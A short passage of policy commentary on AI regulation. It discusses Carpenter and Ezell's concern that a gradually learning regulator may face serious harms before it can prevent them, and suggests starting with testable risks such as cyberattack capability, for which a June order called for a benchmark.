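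Carpenter and Ezell recognise that if a regulator learns gradually, the worst harm could happen before it has learned enough to prevent it. A regulator could reduce that risk by starting with dangers it can already test for. Skill at cyberattacks is the obvious candidate, since the June order told agencies to develop a benchmark for it.
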